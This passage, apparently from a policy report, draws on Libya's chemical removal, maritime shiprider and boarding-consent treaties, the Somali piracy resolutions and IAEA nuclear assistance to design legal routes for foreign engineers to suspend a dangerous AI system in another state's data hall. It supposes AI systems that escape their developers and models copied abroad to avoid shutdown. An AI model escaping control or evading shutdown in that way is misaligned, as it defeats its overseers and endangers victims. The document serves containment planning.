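| Costa Rica reports foreign technical support | Shutdown of the finance ministry's systems | About a week |
| Costa Rica's main tax system returns | The same shutdown | About 8 weeks |
| Full US team reaches Ukraine | Arrival of the advance party; date of request not public | About a week |
| Security Council authorises the removal of Libya's chemicals | Libya's letter | 6 days |
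| The chemicals leave Libya | Libya's letter | 42 days |
| The German plant finishes destroying them | Libya's letter | About 16 months |

Six days is fast for the Security Council, but Libya had already consulted others for months and had done the hardest part itself by moving the chemicals to a safer area. A government that had lost control of the road to its storage site could not have moved them.

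An AI system would in some ways be easier to remove than Libya's chemicals were. Engineers can erase a model on site in minutes, without a ship or a foreign plant, though investigators might want to take a few drives as evidence. But copies of the model can remain anywhere, whereas the chemicals were out of Libya once the tanks left Misrata.

### Shiprider agreements

A government can also consent by treaty before an emergency. Coast guards have the most experience with this, because a small country may have a huge area of sea to police and very few ships.

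A shiprider is an officer who travels on another state's vessel with their own government's legal authority. Under an early arrangement between the United States and Panama, described by FAOLEX, a UN legal database, American coast guard vessels patrolling Panamanian waters had to display Panama's flag and carry at least two Panamanian officials. Only the Panamanians could board a suspect ship. The Americans supplied the vessels and training but had no jurisdiction.

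Under the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Panama Supplementary Arrangement on U.S. Coast Guard Assistance* (2002), the shiprider carries out any search, seizure or arrest according to the shiprider's own national law. The foreign crew may help only if the shiprider expressly asks, and only in the way requested, but they may still use force in self-defence.

Papua New Guinea signed an agreement with a shiprider provision in May 2023. *PM Marape Highlights Significance of Ship Rider Agreement* (PNG Prime Minister's Office, 2023) presents the agreement as an answer to the country's limited capacity and resources. By February 2025 there had been at least three joint patrols, each on a different American vessel with two Papua New Guinean officers, according to *Strengthening Pacific Security* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025). Such an agreement seems to let a state with few resources of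 its own keep legal control of work that it cannot do alone.

Some agreements work without a local officer on board. According to The Gleaner (2025), American officers must telephone a designated Jamaican authority for permission to search a ship in Jamaican waters if no Jamaican shiprider is present. Samoa's updated agreement lets the US Coast Guard board vessels at Samoa's request in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Micronesia went further in October 2022 with an agreement that Georgetown University describes as the first to let the United States act on Micronesia's behalf in its zone.

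### When silence counts as permission

The Proliferation Security Initiative is an American-led effort, begun in 2003, to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Under it, the United States has signed ship-boarding agreements with countries that register many merchant ships. A ship in international waters is normally under the sole authority of the state whose flag it flies, so a foreign navy that suspects its cargo must ask that state for permission to board. The agreements set deadlines for the reply.

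The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) treats a government as having agreed to a boarding request if it acknowledges the request but does not respond within four hours. The boarding party may then inspect documents, question people and search the ship. If it finds weapons, it needs further authority to detain the ship and instructions on what to do with the cargo.

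Under the Panama arrangement, two hours' silence in response to a request to board a ship counts as consent. The arrangement originally covered drug trafficking, and the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004) extended it to weapons. Liberia's weapons agreement has the same two-hour rule, according to the Arms Control Association.

Other governments bargained for stricter terms. The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) requires the boarding state to try to contact Belize again after two hours' silence. If nobody answers, that state may board to check the ship's nationality, and may search for weapons only once it is satisfied that the ship is Belizean. The department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Croatia* (2005) sets a four-hour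 deadline but forbids boarding without express written permission. The department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) sets a two-hour deadline for confirming a ship's nationality and has no rule that silence means consent.

| US agreement with | Time to answer | Clock starts at | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 2 hours | Receipt of the request | Boarding and search allowed |
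| Marshall Islands | 4 hours | Acknowledgement of the request | Boarding and search allowed |
| Belize | 2 hours | Acknowledgement, itself due within 2 hours | Second attempt at contact, then a check of documents, then a search |
| Croatia | 4 hours | Receipt of a written request | No boarding |
| Bahamas | 2 hours, to confirm nationality | First request | No boarding |

The clock's starting point matters greatly for a state that cannot act. If the clock starts at acknowledgement, the silence rule helps when a duty officer replies but the ministry then cannot decide. It may not help when nobody is there to acknowledge the request. Panama's clock starts at receipt, so it also covers an unstaffed office.

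These silence rules meet the requirement that a state actually express its consent, because the state did so when it joined the treaty. But they apply only to ships in international waters, and no government in the table agreed that its silence would let foreigners into a building on its land. A state may also accept the rule for one partner and reject it for others. A 2003 Caribbean treaty on drug trafficking, printed in Tractatenblad's *Agreement concerning co-operation in suppressing illicit maritime and air trafficking* (2003), lets each member choose its consent procedure. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Belize declared that other members could board its ships in international waters only with its express written consent.

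It is unclear how often anyone has boarded a ship by treating a government's silence as consent. Critics warned early on that the initiative's effectiveness would be hard to measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). The treaties are therefore good evidence that governments will accept such terms, but weak evidence of how well the terms work.

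### What an advance consent for data centers would contain

A data-center treaty could combine both kinds of agreement. If the host state did not respond, other states could take only limited, reversible measures from a distance. Entering the building would require an officer of the host state.

| Term | Maritime model | Data-center version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | Two countries' incident response teams trace serious attacks to named addresses |
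| Contact | An office able to respond at any time | Three named officials, whom the partners call in regular drills |
| Deadline | Panama: 2 hours from receipt | 2 hours from delivery to all three |
| Effect of silence | Belize: a check first, then a search | Confirm the address with carriers, then remotely suspend the named tenant's chips; no entry and no deletion |
| Entry | Shiprider | A host officer gives the orders and foreign engineers help on request |
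| Other helpers | Marshall Islands may extend the rights to third states | Named countries with skilled engineers may act for the victim |
| Mistakes | Bahamas: redress for unfounded suspicion or excessive measures | Compensation for the landlord and other tenants |
| Withdrawal | Marshall Islands: one year's notice | One year's notice for the treaty; any single operation ends when the host says so |

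In the data-hall example, the victims might send their request at 8 p.m. If an official agrees at 8:30, a police officer can meet the landlord at the hall while foreign engineers join by video and point out the right racks. If none of the three officials answers, the assisting state may remotely suspend the 300 chips from 10 p.m. It must then report what it did, and the engineers must wait for an officer before they enter the hall.

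Two hours is more than enough time for the tenant to copy the model elsewhere, so the victims should ask the carriers to cut the connection as soon as they send the request. The treaty could require each data center to keep a separate management line that the tenant could not use, so that the cut would not lock out the assisting state as well. The request must also stay secret from the tenant, so the treaty should not copy the Croatian agreement's provision allowing officials to tell a ship's master about a boarding in advance.

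Advance consent would help most where a working government has signed the treaty but has no one available at night with the skill or authority to act. It would do little about an armed group at a checkpoint, although it might still permit remote suspension of the servers beyond the checkpoint. In a collapsed state, it could be the only valid consent, because treaties normally survive a change of government. But no one would be there to check the evidence, accompany the engineers or tell them to stop. Automatic consent therefore seems too risky in a collapsed state for anything beyond suspending the servers, unless an outside body reviews the evidence first.

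A government could not negotiate such a treaty during an attack. Liberia and the United States began talks on a new shiprider agreement in 2024 and did not sign it until 2026, according to The Liberian Post, even though they had cooperated at sea for years.

### Objections and possible safeguards

The bargaining would be unequal. Under the ship-boarding agreement, the Marshall Islands police may ask to board American ships just as the US Navy may ask to board Marshallese ones, but the Marshall Islands has no navy. A data-center treaty would be similarly lopsided, since the country with the engineers would mostly be acting on the other's territory. The stronger country may also have other kinds of influence. At the signing in Monrovia, the American envoy mentioned that the United States had invested more than $300 million in Liberia's armed forces over two decades. International law invalidates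 a treaty obtained by threats of force, but not normally one signed for fear of losing aid.

Still, the differences between the agreements suggest that small states have some bargaining power. Croatia refused to let silence count as consent and kept most passenger ships in the Adriatic out of its agreement. Belize insisted on a second attempt at contact. Governments might get better terms if they negotiated as a region. A standard text from an international body, like the treaty on nuclear emergency assistance, would give them a starting point.

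A helper might also use its access to spy. Cyber Command openly uses what its hunt forward teams learn abroad to defend American networks, and it also conducts offensive operations. In 1999, newspapers citing American officials reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A host government that remembers this may prefer to rely on its own staff, even if they respond more slowly than foreigners would.

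The host could choose which machines the visitors see, have its own staff type the commands, and record every session. It could also require the visitors to leave copied data behind, and invite engineers from a smaller country or a private firm. These measures would work fairly well for 300 chips in one hall but are weaker for remote access, because a host without skilled staff might not notice that the visitors had left themselves a way to reconnect. An engineer from a third country could review the recordings afterwards, but few governments have arranged for one to do so.

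Domestic law may forbid foreign help. Costa Rica's constitution requires the legislature to approve the entry of foreign troops, so a minister alone could not invite a military cyber team. Even a signed agreement may have to wait for lawmakers to approve it. Papua New Guinea's prime minister put the shiprider agreement before parliament in June 2023, where members debated it and then adjourned to consider it further. The United States and the Bahamas signed their ship-boarding agreement in August 2008, but it was still not in force in February 2011.

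A state normally cannot escape a treaty by citing its own law, unless its consent to the treaty obviously breached a domestic rule of fundamental importance. Even if the treaty is binding, local police might refuse to let foreign engineers in, or a court might order them out. Civilian engineers working under a local officer would avoid some of these problems, since they are not troops and the officer exercises the state's power. The host would still need a statute that lets the officer seize or suspend a private tenant's servers, because a treaty cannot give the officer that power if the host's own law does not recognise it.

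## Security Council authorisation of action in Somali waters

In 2008 Somalia's recognised government wanted to stop piracy off its coast but had no navy. It had no treaty giving foreign warships advance consent to enter its waters, so it wrote to the UN Security Council, which authorised other states to enter Somali waters and later to act on Somali land. Few other states have admitted so openly that they could not police their own territory and then let others police it for years.

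### Why pirates were safe near the shore

International law defines piracy partly by where it happens. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, piracy is violence or detention that people on one private ship commit for private ends against another ship on the high seas. Any state's warships may seize a pirate ship there, and that state's courts may try the crew. A country's territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from its coast. Inside them, the same attack is "armed robbery at sea", and only the coastal state may police it.

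Pirates in the Gulf of Aden could attack ships in international waters and quickly return to Somali waters, as the American Society of International Law's *International Legal Responses to Piracy off the Coast of Somalia* explains. They often anchored the captured ship near the Somali shore until its owner paid a ransom. At the height of the piracy, ransoms averaged more than $5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Piracy off the Horn of Africa*. A warship in pursuit had to stop at the 12-mile limit of Somali waters unless Somalia allowed it to continue.

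### The consent letter and the three resolutions

In November 2007 the UN secretary-general told the Council that Somalia's Transitional Federal Government would welcome help. The next month the United States approached Britain and France about a resolution. According to *Somalia Piracy* (2008), a leaked US State Department cable, Britain usually drafted the Council's texts on Somalia but wanted to concentrate on the situation on land, so it let the Americans write this one. On 27 February 2008 Somalia's ambassador to the UN wrote to the Council consenting to urgent assistance in securing the waters off Somalia's coast.

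The Council adopted resolution 1816 on 2 June, 96 days after the letter. The vote was unanimous and the meeting took 25 minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Acts of Piracy, Armed Robbery off Somalia's Coast* (2008). The delay came before the meeting. According to the cable, much private work went into easing the concerns of Indonesia, Vietnam and China. The resolution allowed states cooperating with the Somali government to enter its territorial waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against piracy and armed robbery, as long as they acted consistently with the law that applies on the high seas.

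Attacks increased after the vote. By November the State Department thought resolution 1816 was inadequate, partly because most attacks took place outside territorial waters. It considered the ordinary powers on the high seas off Somalia too narrow and wanted the next resolution to authorise all necessary means there too. But resolution 1846, adopted on 2 December 2008, extended the existing permission for twelve months, and its "all necessary means" still applied only within Somali waters (United Nations' *Security Council Decides States, Regional Organizations May Use 'All Necessary Means'* (2008)).

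Two weeks later, resolution 1851 allowed "all necessary measures that are appropriate in Somalia", which the American and British foreign ministers took to include action on land. The resolution followed a letter of 9 December from Somalia's president. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, argued that naval operations alone were not enough. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes States to Use Land-Based Operations in Somalia* (2008) records that South Africa worried that raids could kill innocent Somalis, and that Belgium wanted strict control and a time limit. The permission to act on land expired on the same date as the permission to act in territorial waters.

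The Council renewed these powers regularly until 2021, each time with Somalia's written consent. Gottlieb (2015), in *The Security Council's Maritime Piracy Resolutions*, lists the dates of the early letters:

| Resolution | Somali letter | Adoption | Days between | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | 27 February 2008 | 2 June 2008 | 96 | Entry into territorial waters for six months |
| 1846 | 20 November 2008 | 2 December 2008 | 12 | The same for twelve months |
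| 1851 | 9 December 2008 | 16 December 2008 | 7 | Action on land |
| 1950 | 20 October 2010 | 23 November 2010 | 34 | Renewal |
| 2020 | 10 November 2011 | 22 November 2011 | 12 | Renewal |
| 2077 | 5 November 2012 | 21 November 2012 | 16 | Renewal |
| 2125 | 12 November 2013 | 18 November 2013 | 6 | Renewal |

The later votes followed Somalia's letters much more quickly, probably because the members had already agreed on most of the wording. But the comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the Council became, because everyone knew when a renewal was due and Somalia could time its letter accordingly.

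### The limits that Indonesia and others wanted

Any state may act against pirates on the high seas, but only states that the Somali government had named in advance to the secretary-general could do so in Somali waters. Somalia therefore kept control, at least formally, over whose warships entered. These states also had to report their actions to the Council and could not obstruct other countries' ships passing peacefully through.

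Another clause provided that resolution 1816 applied only to Somalia and "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law". Customary law develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law permits or requires it. If a dozen navies chased criminals into another country's waters and nobody objected, lawyers might later cite this as evidence of a general right to do so. The clause is a strong argument for any country that disputes such a right. Tullio Treves, a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, thought the clause might eventually lose its effect if the Council routinely granted similar permissions elsewhere (Treves (2009), in *Piracy, Law of the Sea, and Use of Force*).

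Indonesia pressed hardest for these limits. Its representative, Hasan Kleib, told the Council that the resolution must not modify the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which had taken decades to negotiate, and should apply only in Somali waters with Somalia's prior consent. He also urged caution about piracy "in other parts of the globe", according to the UN Security Council's *5902nd meeting* (2008). Indonesia had a particular reason to worry about precedent because it is an archipelago with busy shipping lanes and piracy in its own waters. In 2004, it and Malaysia had rejected the idea of American patrols in the Strait of Malacca.

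China, Vietnam and Libya made similar statements. South Africa insisted that the threat to international peace was the situation in Somalia, and that piracy was only a symptom of it. The distinction matters legally because the Council can authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter only after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If piracy itself were such a threat, the Council could authorise similar measures wherever pirates operated.

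The limits seem to have been necessary for a unanimous vote. Treves concludes from the members' statements that some would not have voted in favour without Somalia's consent. States in the region kept to the ordinary rule elsewhere. In January 2009 they adopted a code of conduct on piracy in the western Indian Ocean, under which a ship still needs the coastal state's permission to pursue pirates into its waters.

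The requirement to name navies in advance also made it unclear whether Somalia had to name every cooperating navy again when the Council renewed the powers, as the American Society of International Law's *Suppressing Somali Piracy* points out.

### Why Somalia's consent was not enough

A state can let others police its waters without the Security Council's authorisation. In 1997 Albania agreed that the Italian navy could stop ships carrying Albanian migrants in Albanian waters. In April 2008, seven weeks before resolution 1816, France relied on Somalia's permission to act on Somali soil. After pirates released the crew of the French yacht *Le Ponant* for a ransom, French commandos caught six suspects there and took them to Paris for trial. Treves argues that Somalia's consent makes the resolutions much less revolutionary than they seemed, or not revolutionary at all, since the same operations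 would have been lawful without them.

The Council did not strictly need Somalia's consent, because it can authorise action under Chapter VII against a government's wishes. Consent or Chapter VII authorisation should have been enough alone, so it is puzzling that the Council insisted on both.

Gottlieb sees two practical benefits in the resolution. It removed doubts about whether such a weak government had the authority to consent, and it let navies operate regularly without asking permission each time, as France had to. Somalia's ambassador evidently saw some benefit too, since he supported a resolution under Chapter VII even though, as he wrote to the Council on 12 May, his government had already authorised a number of states to enter its waters.

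Treves adds that insisting on consent showed respect for sovereignty and strengthened the transitional government. It may also have avoided an argument about where Somali waters ended. A Somali law of 1972 claimed a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, and Treves found no record of its repeal, although Somalia had since ratified a treaty that sets the limit at 12. With Somalia's consent, navies had a legal basis for their patrols whichever limit applied.

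The government's authority was in serious doubt. It occupied Somalia's seat at the UN but controlled only parts of the capital and a few other places, and it depended on Ethiopian troops who were about to leave. The main pirate bases were in Puntland, which ran its own affairs, and on the central coast. On 16 December 2008, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned the Council that a dispute between the president and the prime minister could affect the government's ability to function. The president, Abdullahi Yusuf Ahmed, who had just written in support of action on land, resigned before the end of the month.

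There was still a good case for accepting the government's consent. Like Yemen's president in 2015, the government had no recognised rival. If nobody could consent for Somalia, pirates would have been safest where the state was weakest. The permission was narrow and expired after a fixed period, and Somalia could refuse to renew it, as it eventually did.

However, a government that depends on foreign troops and money to survive cannot easily refuse the states that provide them. The Somali government also had little contact with the people living near the pirate bases, who would bear the risk of any raid it accepted. This objection seems much stronger for attacks on land than for patrols at sea, where few bystanders were likely to get hurt. Costa Rica wanted the paragraph on land operations to state explicitly that the Somali government had to agree to any planned action.

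Relying on both Somalia's consent and the Security Council's authority was sensible, even if it was redundant on a strict legal reading. A court that doubted the government's consent could rely on the Council's authority, and countries that feared an overactive Council could take reassurance from Somalia's request.

The Council has also authorised action in Somalia without a request from a Somali government. On 3 December 1992, when the state had collapsed and famine was spreading, it authorised an American-led force, and marines landed six days later. Council members stressed that the situation was unique, as they did again in 2008.

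### Captured suspects and the strike on the beach

The resolutions let navies catch pirates but did not provide a court to try them. The Danish warship *Absalon* captured ten suspects on 17 September 2008. After six days the Danish government had the suspects put ashore on a Somali beach, with their weapons and ladders confiscated. It feared that Somali authorities might torture or execute them, and it did not want to try them in Denmark because it might be unable to deport them after they served their sentences. Other navies had similar problems. According to the State Department cable, one warship had held suspects for almost six months while its government looked for someone to prosecute them.

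Jack Lang, the UN's special adviser on piracy, reported in January 2011 that navies were releasing more than 90% of the suspects they caught. By then, Britain, the United States and the EU had made agreements for Kenya to prosecute some of them. Resolution 1851 also encouraged the use of shipriders, officers from countries willing to hold trials, who could make the arrests. But it was still unclear whether foreign courts could try people for an attack entirely in Somali waters, since such an attack did not meet the usual definition of piracy. Gottlieb thinks resolution 1816 may have treated those waters as high seas for this purpose, but concedes that a criminal court might give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

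The legal gap took months to close but was a small part of the problem. Navies rarely used their new powers. Gottlieb attributes this mainly to how the pirates operated. Most attacks took place on the high seas, and once pirates had hostages, navies usually avoided chasing them into Somali waters or storming the ship.

The first publicly acknowledged strike on land under the resolutions came on 15 May 2012, 41 months after the Council authorised action on land. The EU had extended its naval mission's mandate to the Somali coast that March. Helicopters attacked a pirate base on the beach near Harardhere at night and destroyed boats and supplies, without landing any troops. A pirate commander said the base had been a key supply centre.

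### Why the attacks fell

The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), part of the International Chamber of Commerce, collects reports of attacks from ships. It attributed these to Somali pirates:

| Year | Attacks, including attempts | Ships hijacked | Share hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 218 | 47 | 22% |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
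| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% |

From 2014 to 2023 the yearly number never exceeded 11, and in several years it was zero.

**Naval patrols** were not enough to reduce the number of attacks at first. About 20 states had warships in the area by early 2009, yet attacks nearly doubled that year and stayed above 200 a year for the next two years. There might have been more without the patrols. The patrols protected some routes, but pirates responded by attacking farther from shore. In November 2008 they seized a Saudi oil tanker, the *Sirius Star*, hundreds of miles off Kenya. Half of all attacks between 2009 and 2011 took place more than 350 kilometres from land, according to a UN analysis that Gottlieb cites, and no fleet could watch an area that large.

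Better protection on board probably explains much of why pirates hijacked 28 ships in 2011, down from 49 in 2010, even though they attacked slightly more often. This is what one would expect if more crews had put up barbed wire, installed water cannon, kept a better lookout or hired armed guards. The industry also often pointed out that pirates had never hijacked a ship with armed guards on board. That is some evidence that guards work, but owners who pay for guards probably take other precautions too, and those may explain part of the guarded ships' record. More countries were allowing guards on their ships at the time. The Council did not endorse the practice until November 2012, when attacks were already falling fast.

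**Changes ashore** are the hardest to assess. Kenya and other countries were convicting more pirates, Puntland was building a maritime police force, and Somalia formed a new federal government in 2012. Some coastal communities had turned against the pirates. The EU's strike may have frightened the men who financed the attacks, but it cannot have started the decline, because hijackings had already fallen sharply the year before.

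All of these measures expanded between 2010 and 2012, so comparing yearly totals cannot separate their effects. Comparing guarded and unguarded ships of the same speed and height, on the same route in the same month, would help isolate the effect of guards. The month matters because rough seas during the southwest monsoon keep small boats ashore, which is how the International Chamber of Commerce explained a quarter without attacks in 2025. Patrols are harder to study because navies send ships where they expect attacks. In 2013 the secretary-general listed guards and other self-protection among the factors "believed to have contributed" to the decline, which fairly describes the evidence.

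The legal authorisation itself probably had little effect. Gottlieb argues that its value lay in warning pirates that they would have no safe haven. But attacks nearly doubled in the year after the warning, and for more than three years no one publicly used the authority to act on land.

### The end of the authorisation and the return of piracy

By 2021 Somalia wanted the authorisation to end. It argued that attacks had fallen, that its government should take over more of the work, and that other states should address the poverty behind piracy. The United States first proposed renewing the authorisation for twelve months, and Somalia suggested two. They settled on three, according to Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2021). France warned that such a short renewal could create a security vacuum, and Estonia complained that it made planning difficult.

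On 26 February 2022 Somalia told the Council that it no longer requested renewal, because the resolution had achieved its purpose. The authorisation expired on 3 March without public announcement, as The Kenya Times reported. The EU's naval force, EU NAVFOR (2022), said it would continue its work outside Somali territorial waters. Daily Maverick's *Lapse of Security Council's anti-piracy resolution may spell greater maritime security autonomy* predicted that foreign countries would find it harder to cite piracy to justify their military presence.

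Somalia has since allowed foreign warships into its waters by bilateral agreement. One such agreement made the Turkish navy responsible for protecting those waters, according to ISS, a South African research institute. ISS expects that Turkey would prioritise its own assets, such as a drilling mission that arrived off central Somalia in April 2026. Help from a single state is easier to arrange than a Council resolution, but that state may have other things to protect.

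Piracy returned in late 2023, well after the authorisation lapsed, when the Houthis had begun attacking ships in the Red Sea and foreign navies had moved there. On 14 December pirates hijacked the bulk carrier *Ruen* and took it to the Somali coast. Indian commandos recaptured it three months later, after the pirates had sailed it back to the high seas, where India did not need anyone's permission to board it.

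MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Bureau counted eight incidents off Somalia in 2024, five in 2025 and 13 in the first seven months of 2026. AFP's *Piracy attacks off Somalia surge in 2026* (2026), using different records, reports at least 15 by late August, the most since 2013. From January to September, Somali pirates hijacked eight vessels and took 94% of the crew members held hostage worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026). The 2026 total is still a small fraction of the number of attacks around 2010.

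The timing suggests that warships matter more than legal permission. The IMB credited naval presence with containing the threat in 2025 (International Chamber of Commerce, *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025*, 2026), and Bloomberg's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) linked the rise in 2026 to two regional conflicts that had reduced patrols. But once again, a second possible cause had changed at nearly the same time. The shipping industry stopped designating the Indian Ocean a high-risk area in January 2023, which gave owners less reason to pay for guards.

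### What a similar resolution could do for AI servers

Suppose the government controls the capital but not the district where the data hall stands, and some states doubt its right to invite foreigners in. It could send the Council a letter of consent, and the Council could authorise named countries to suspend the tenant's servers. The Council's authorisation would protect those countries if a court later found the consent invalid or a coup removed the minister who had signed it.

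Several terms of the Somali resolutions would suit this purpose. The host would choose which countries could act and notify the secretary-general. The permission would expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless the host asked to extend it, since disabling one data hall should take much less time than policing piracy at sea. The countries that acted would have to report what they had done. A clause stating that the resolution does not affect customary law would reassure countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia, which have their own data centers and would not want foreigners to gain a general right to enter them. But the phrase "all necessary means" would be too broad for a building that also holds a bank's records, so the text should list the permitted acts.

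Speed is the biggest problem. Resolution 1816 took 96 days, and the fastest early renewal took six days, as did the 2016 resolution on Libya's chemicals. A tenant could copy the AI model abroad in minutes. Council members could agree on a draft resolution in advance, which might reduce the delay to a day or two. But a public meeting would also warn the tenant, who could then copy the model, whereas pirates who were warned could not copy a hijacked tanker.

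Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. None of them supported the Somali pirates, and all depended on the shipping lanes. China told the Council in December 2008 that pirates had attacked six of its vessels, and Russia's navy was already helping to stop attacks. A permanent member might veto action against an AI system that runs on behalf of one of its companies or mainly harms its rivals. The United States and China might also hesitate to set a precedent that other states could use against American and Chinese companies' data centers abroad.

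States had agreed for centuries that piracy was a crime, and most of them accepted the same written definition. They have no comparable agreement on when an AI system is dangerous enough to shut down. Most countries already punish hacking, so they are closer to agreement on a system that breaks into hospitals than on one that has escaped its developer but has not yet done any damage. Security Council members could argue for weeks about whether the escaped system was a threat to peace.

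Evidence would also be harder to share. A helicopter crew can photograph a small boat full of men with rifles and ladders, and the photograph will convince most governments. The evidence against the data hall would be network logs, some of which might come from intelligence agencies that do not want to show them to all fifteen Council members.

Navies could already act on the high seas, where most of the attacks took place, while the Council was negotiating. The resolutions only had to cover Somalia's coastal waters. AI servers are always on some state's territory, so foreign engineers would have to wait for a legal basis before entering the data centre. The closest equivalent to the high seas is the part of the network outside the host country, where carriers can refuse the data centre's traffic without the Council's approval.

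A resolution would be more useful against a recurring problem. If armed groups in a collapsed state rented out data halls for months, as pirates used the Somali coast for years, a standing authorisation could cover later halls even if it came too late for the first. It would need to settle in advance what happens to the seized servers and to anyone found running them. Otherwise the engineers, like the crew of the *Absalon*, could be left holding evidence and suspects that no court was ready to receive.

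## Nuclear emergency assistance as a model for AI emergencies

A government with a lost radioactive source or a damaged reactor can request foreign experts without waiting for a Security Council vote. It can send a form to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, which will look for a country able to help. No international body offers the same service to a government with a dangerous AI system in a rented data hall.

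The service grew out of the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986, which the Soviet Union kept from its neighbours for two days. Five months later, states adopted two treaties. One obliges a government to notify others of an accident that may send radiation across borders. The other, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets out how a government asks for help and what it owes the people sent to help. It had 122 parties by 2020, according to the IAEA.

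### The terms of the Assistance Convention

Under Article 2, a state that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation. The emergency need not have begun on its territory, so a country downwind of a damaged reactor may also ask. The requesting state describes the help it wants, or works this out with the helpers if it does not know. A state that receives a request must answer promptly, but it may decline. Before any emergency, its main duty is to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment it could lend.

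Article 3 puts the requesting state in overall charge of the work on its territory, while the assisting team's leader supervises its staff and equipment. Under Article 4, every party must have a contact point available at all times. Article 6 requires both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. A similar rule for AI emergencies would partly address the fear that foreign engineers might spy, though the nuclear treaty has no inspectors to check compliance.

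Under Article 7, helpers may work for free or ask for reimbursement, and they must consider the needs of developing countries when choosing. Article 8 gives them immunity from arrest and lawsuits for what they do as part of the job, as long as the host has accepted them by name. They must still obey local law and stay out of domestic politics.

Under the liability rules in Article 10, the requesting state agrees not to sue helpers for death, injury or damage on its territory. It takes over claims from third parties and compensates the helpers if their own people are hurt or their equipment is damaged. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. A state may opt out of the immunity and liability rules when it joins, so a team has to check which rules apply before it travels.

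In the data hall, such a rule would protect an engineer who switched off a bank's servers by mistake. It might also persuade a cloud company to lend the engineer. But the convention rests on the assumption that the state asking for help would benefit most from it. Here, most of the benefit would go to hospitals abroad, so it would be hard to justify making Kenya pay a Nairobi bank for an American engineer's mistake. An AI convention should probably make the governments of the foreign victims cover the cost.

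Either the state receiving assistance or the party providing it may ask to end it at any time, after consultation and in writing. The two sides then agree on how to finish the work safely. The same procedure would suit an AI shutdown, because engineers who left a data hall immediately could leave half the servers running.

### From registration to closure

The convention contains little detail on how a team gets from one country to another, so in 2000 the IAEA set up what is now the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). The network's manual, IAEA (2018), describes each step.

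Governments first register teams they could lend, in eight fields that include finding lost sources, measuring contamination, advising on damaged reactors and treating radiation injuries. Team members need valid passports and current vaccinations, and may have to bring their own food and water for 72 hours. A government can also register a private company's staff or equipment if it certifies them as suitable. Registration does not oblige a country to send anyone. The IAEA asks every two years whether the listed resources are still available, and it can remove a team found inadequate in a review. RANET had 22 member countries in 2012, according to the IAEA, and the agency's *Assistance Regardless of Distance* gives a total of 35 by February 2020.

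A government that needs help sends a request through a secure website, or by fax or telephone if necessary. The request gives the time and place of the emergency, the organisation in charge, a contact person and the kind of help wanted. An assistance officer at the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre then searches the register and alerts countries with suitable teams. If the government cannot say what it needs, the IAEA may send a few people to find out.

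The requesting state, the helpers and the IAEA then sign an assistance action plan, which lists the tasks and dates and settles who pays, who leads, what immunities apply and who may speak to the press. The requesting state promises the team "unfettered access" to the people, places and information it needs. Advice alone does not require a plan, so an expert can start advising by telephone while officials are still drafting one.

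Some teams travel, and others analyse samples or data in their own countries. Either the requesting state or the helpers can end a mission at any time. The IAEA may also end it if the work becomes unsafe or the host does not keep to the plan. The mission leader normally reports within a week, and the IAEA writes a fuller account within 60 days.

Regular exercises test these steps. The largest take place every three to five years, and 83 countries and 11 international organisations joined the one in 2017, according to the IAEA. A smaller exercise in March 2020 tested how efficiently 35 countries could request and offer help. The IAEA reports that participants also had to plan Covid tests for arriving teams. The scenario for another exercise, described by HSToday, was that thieves in Mexico had stolen a radiotherapy machine and broken it open, and its radioactive source had turned up in a backpack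 at Mexico City's airport. In December 2013, thieves in Mexico had actually stolen a radioactive source from a truck.

### How often countries use it, and how fast it works

The IAEA's annual figures add up to 3,065 recorded events between 2005 and 2019. Its Incident and Emergency Centre took action in 486 of them, offered help in 124 and sent 22 assistance missions, or about three every two years. The events include earthquake alerts near nuclear sites, and most of the others were probably small enough for the country concerned to handle, so the low number of missions does not mean that the network usually fails. But it leaves only a couple of dozen cases by which to judge RANET, nearly all involving a lost radioactive source or a few injured people.

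The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Chilca* (2018) describes one mission in detail. On the night of 11 January 2012, three workers in Chilca, Peru, were using a radioactive source to check pipe joints for defects. The source got stuck in its guide tube, and they made 97 exposures over about two and a half hours without noticing. Two colleagues put the source back in its container within about a minute. By then one worker had begun vomiting. A local clinic sent him home with a suspected stomach problem.

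The company telephoned Peru's nuclear regulator on 15 January, after the worker's finger had turned red. The regulator interviewed the workers, estimated their doses and got them into hospital. It reported the accident to the IAEA on 19 January. The IAEA offered help the same day, and Peru formally requested it on 20 January. Two French medical experts and an IAEA team leader arrived in Lima on 22 January. One of the French experts flew home the next day with samples for analysis, and the others left on 26 January after advising that the most seriously injured man might need specialised treatment abroad.

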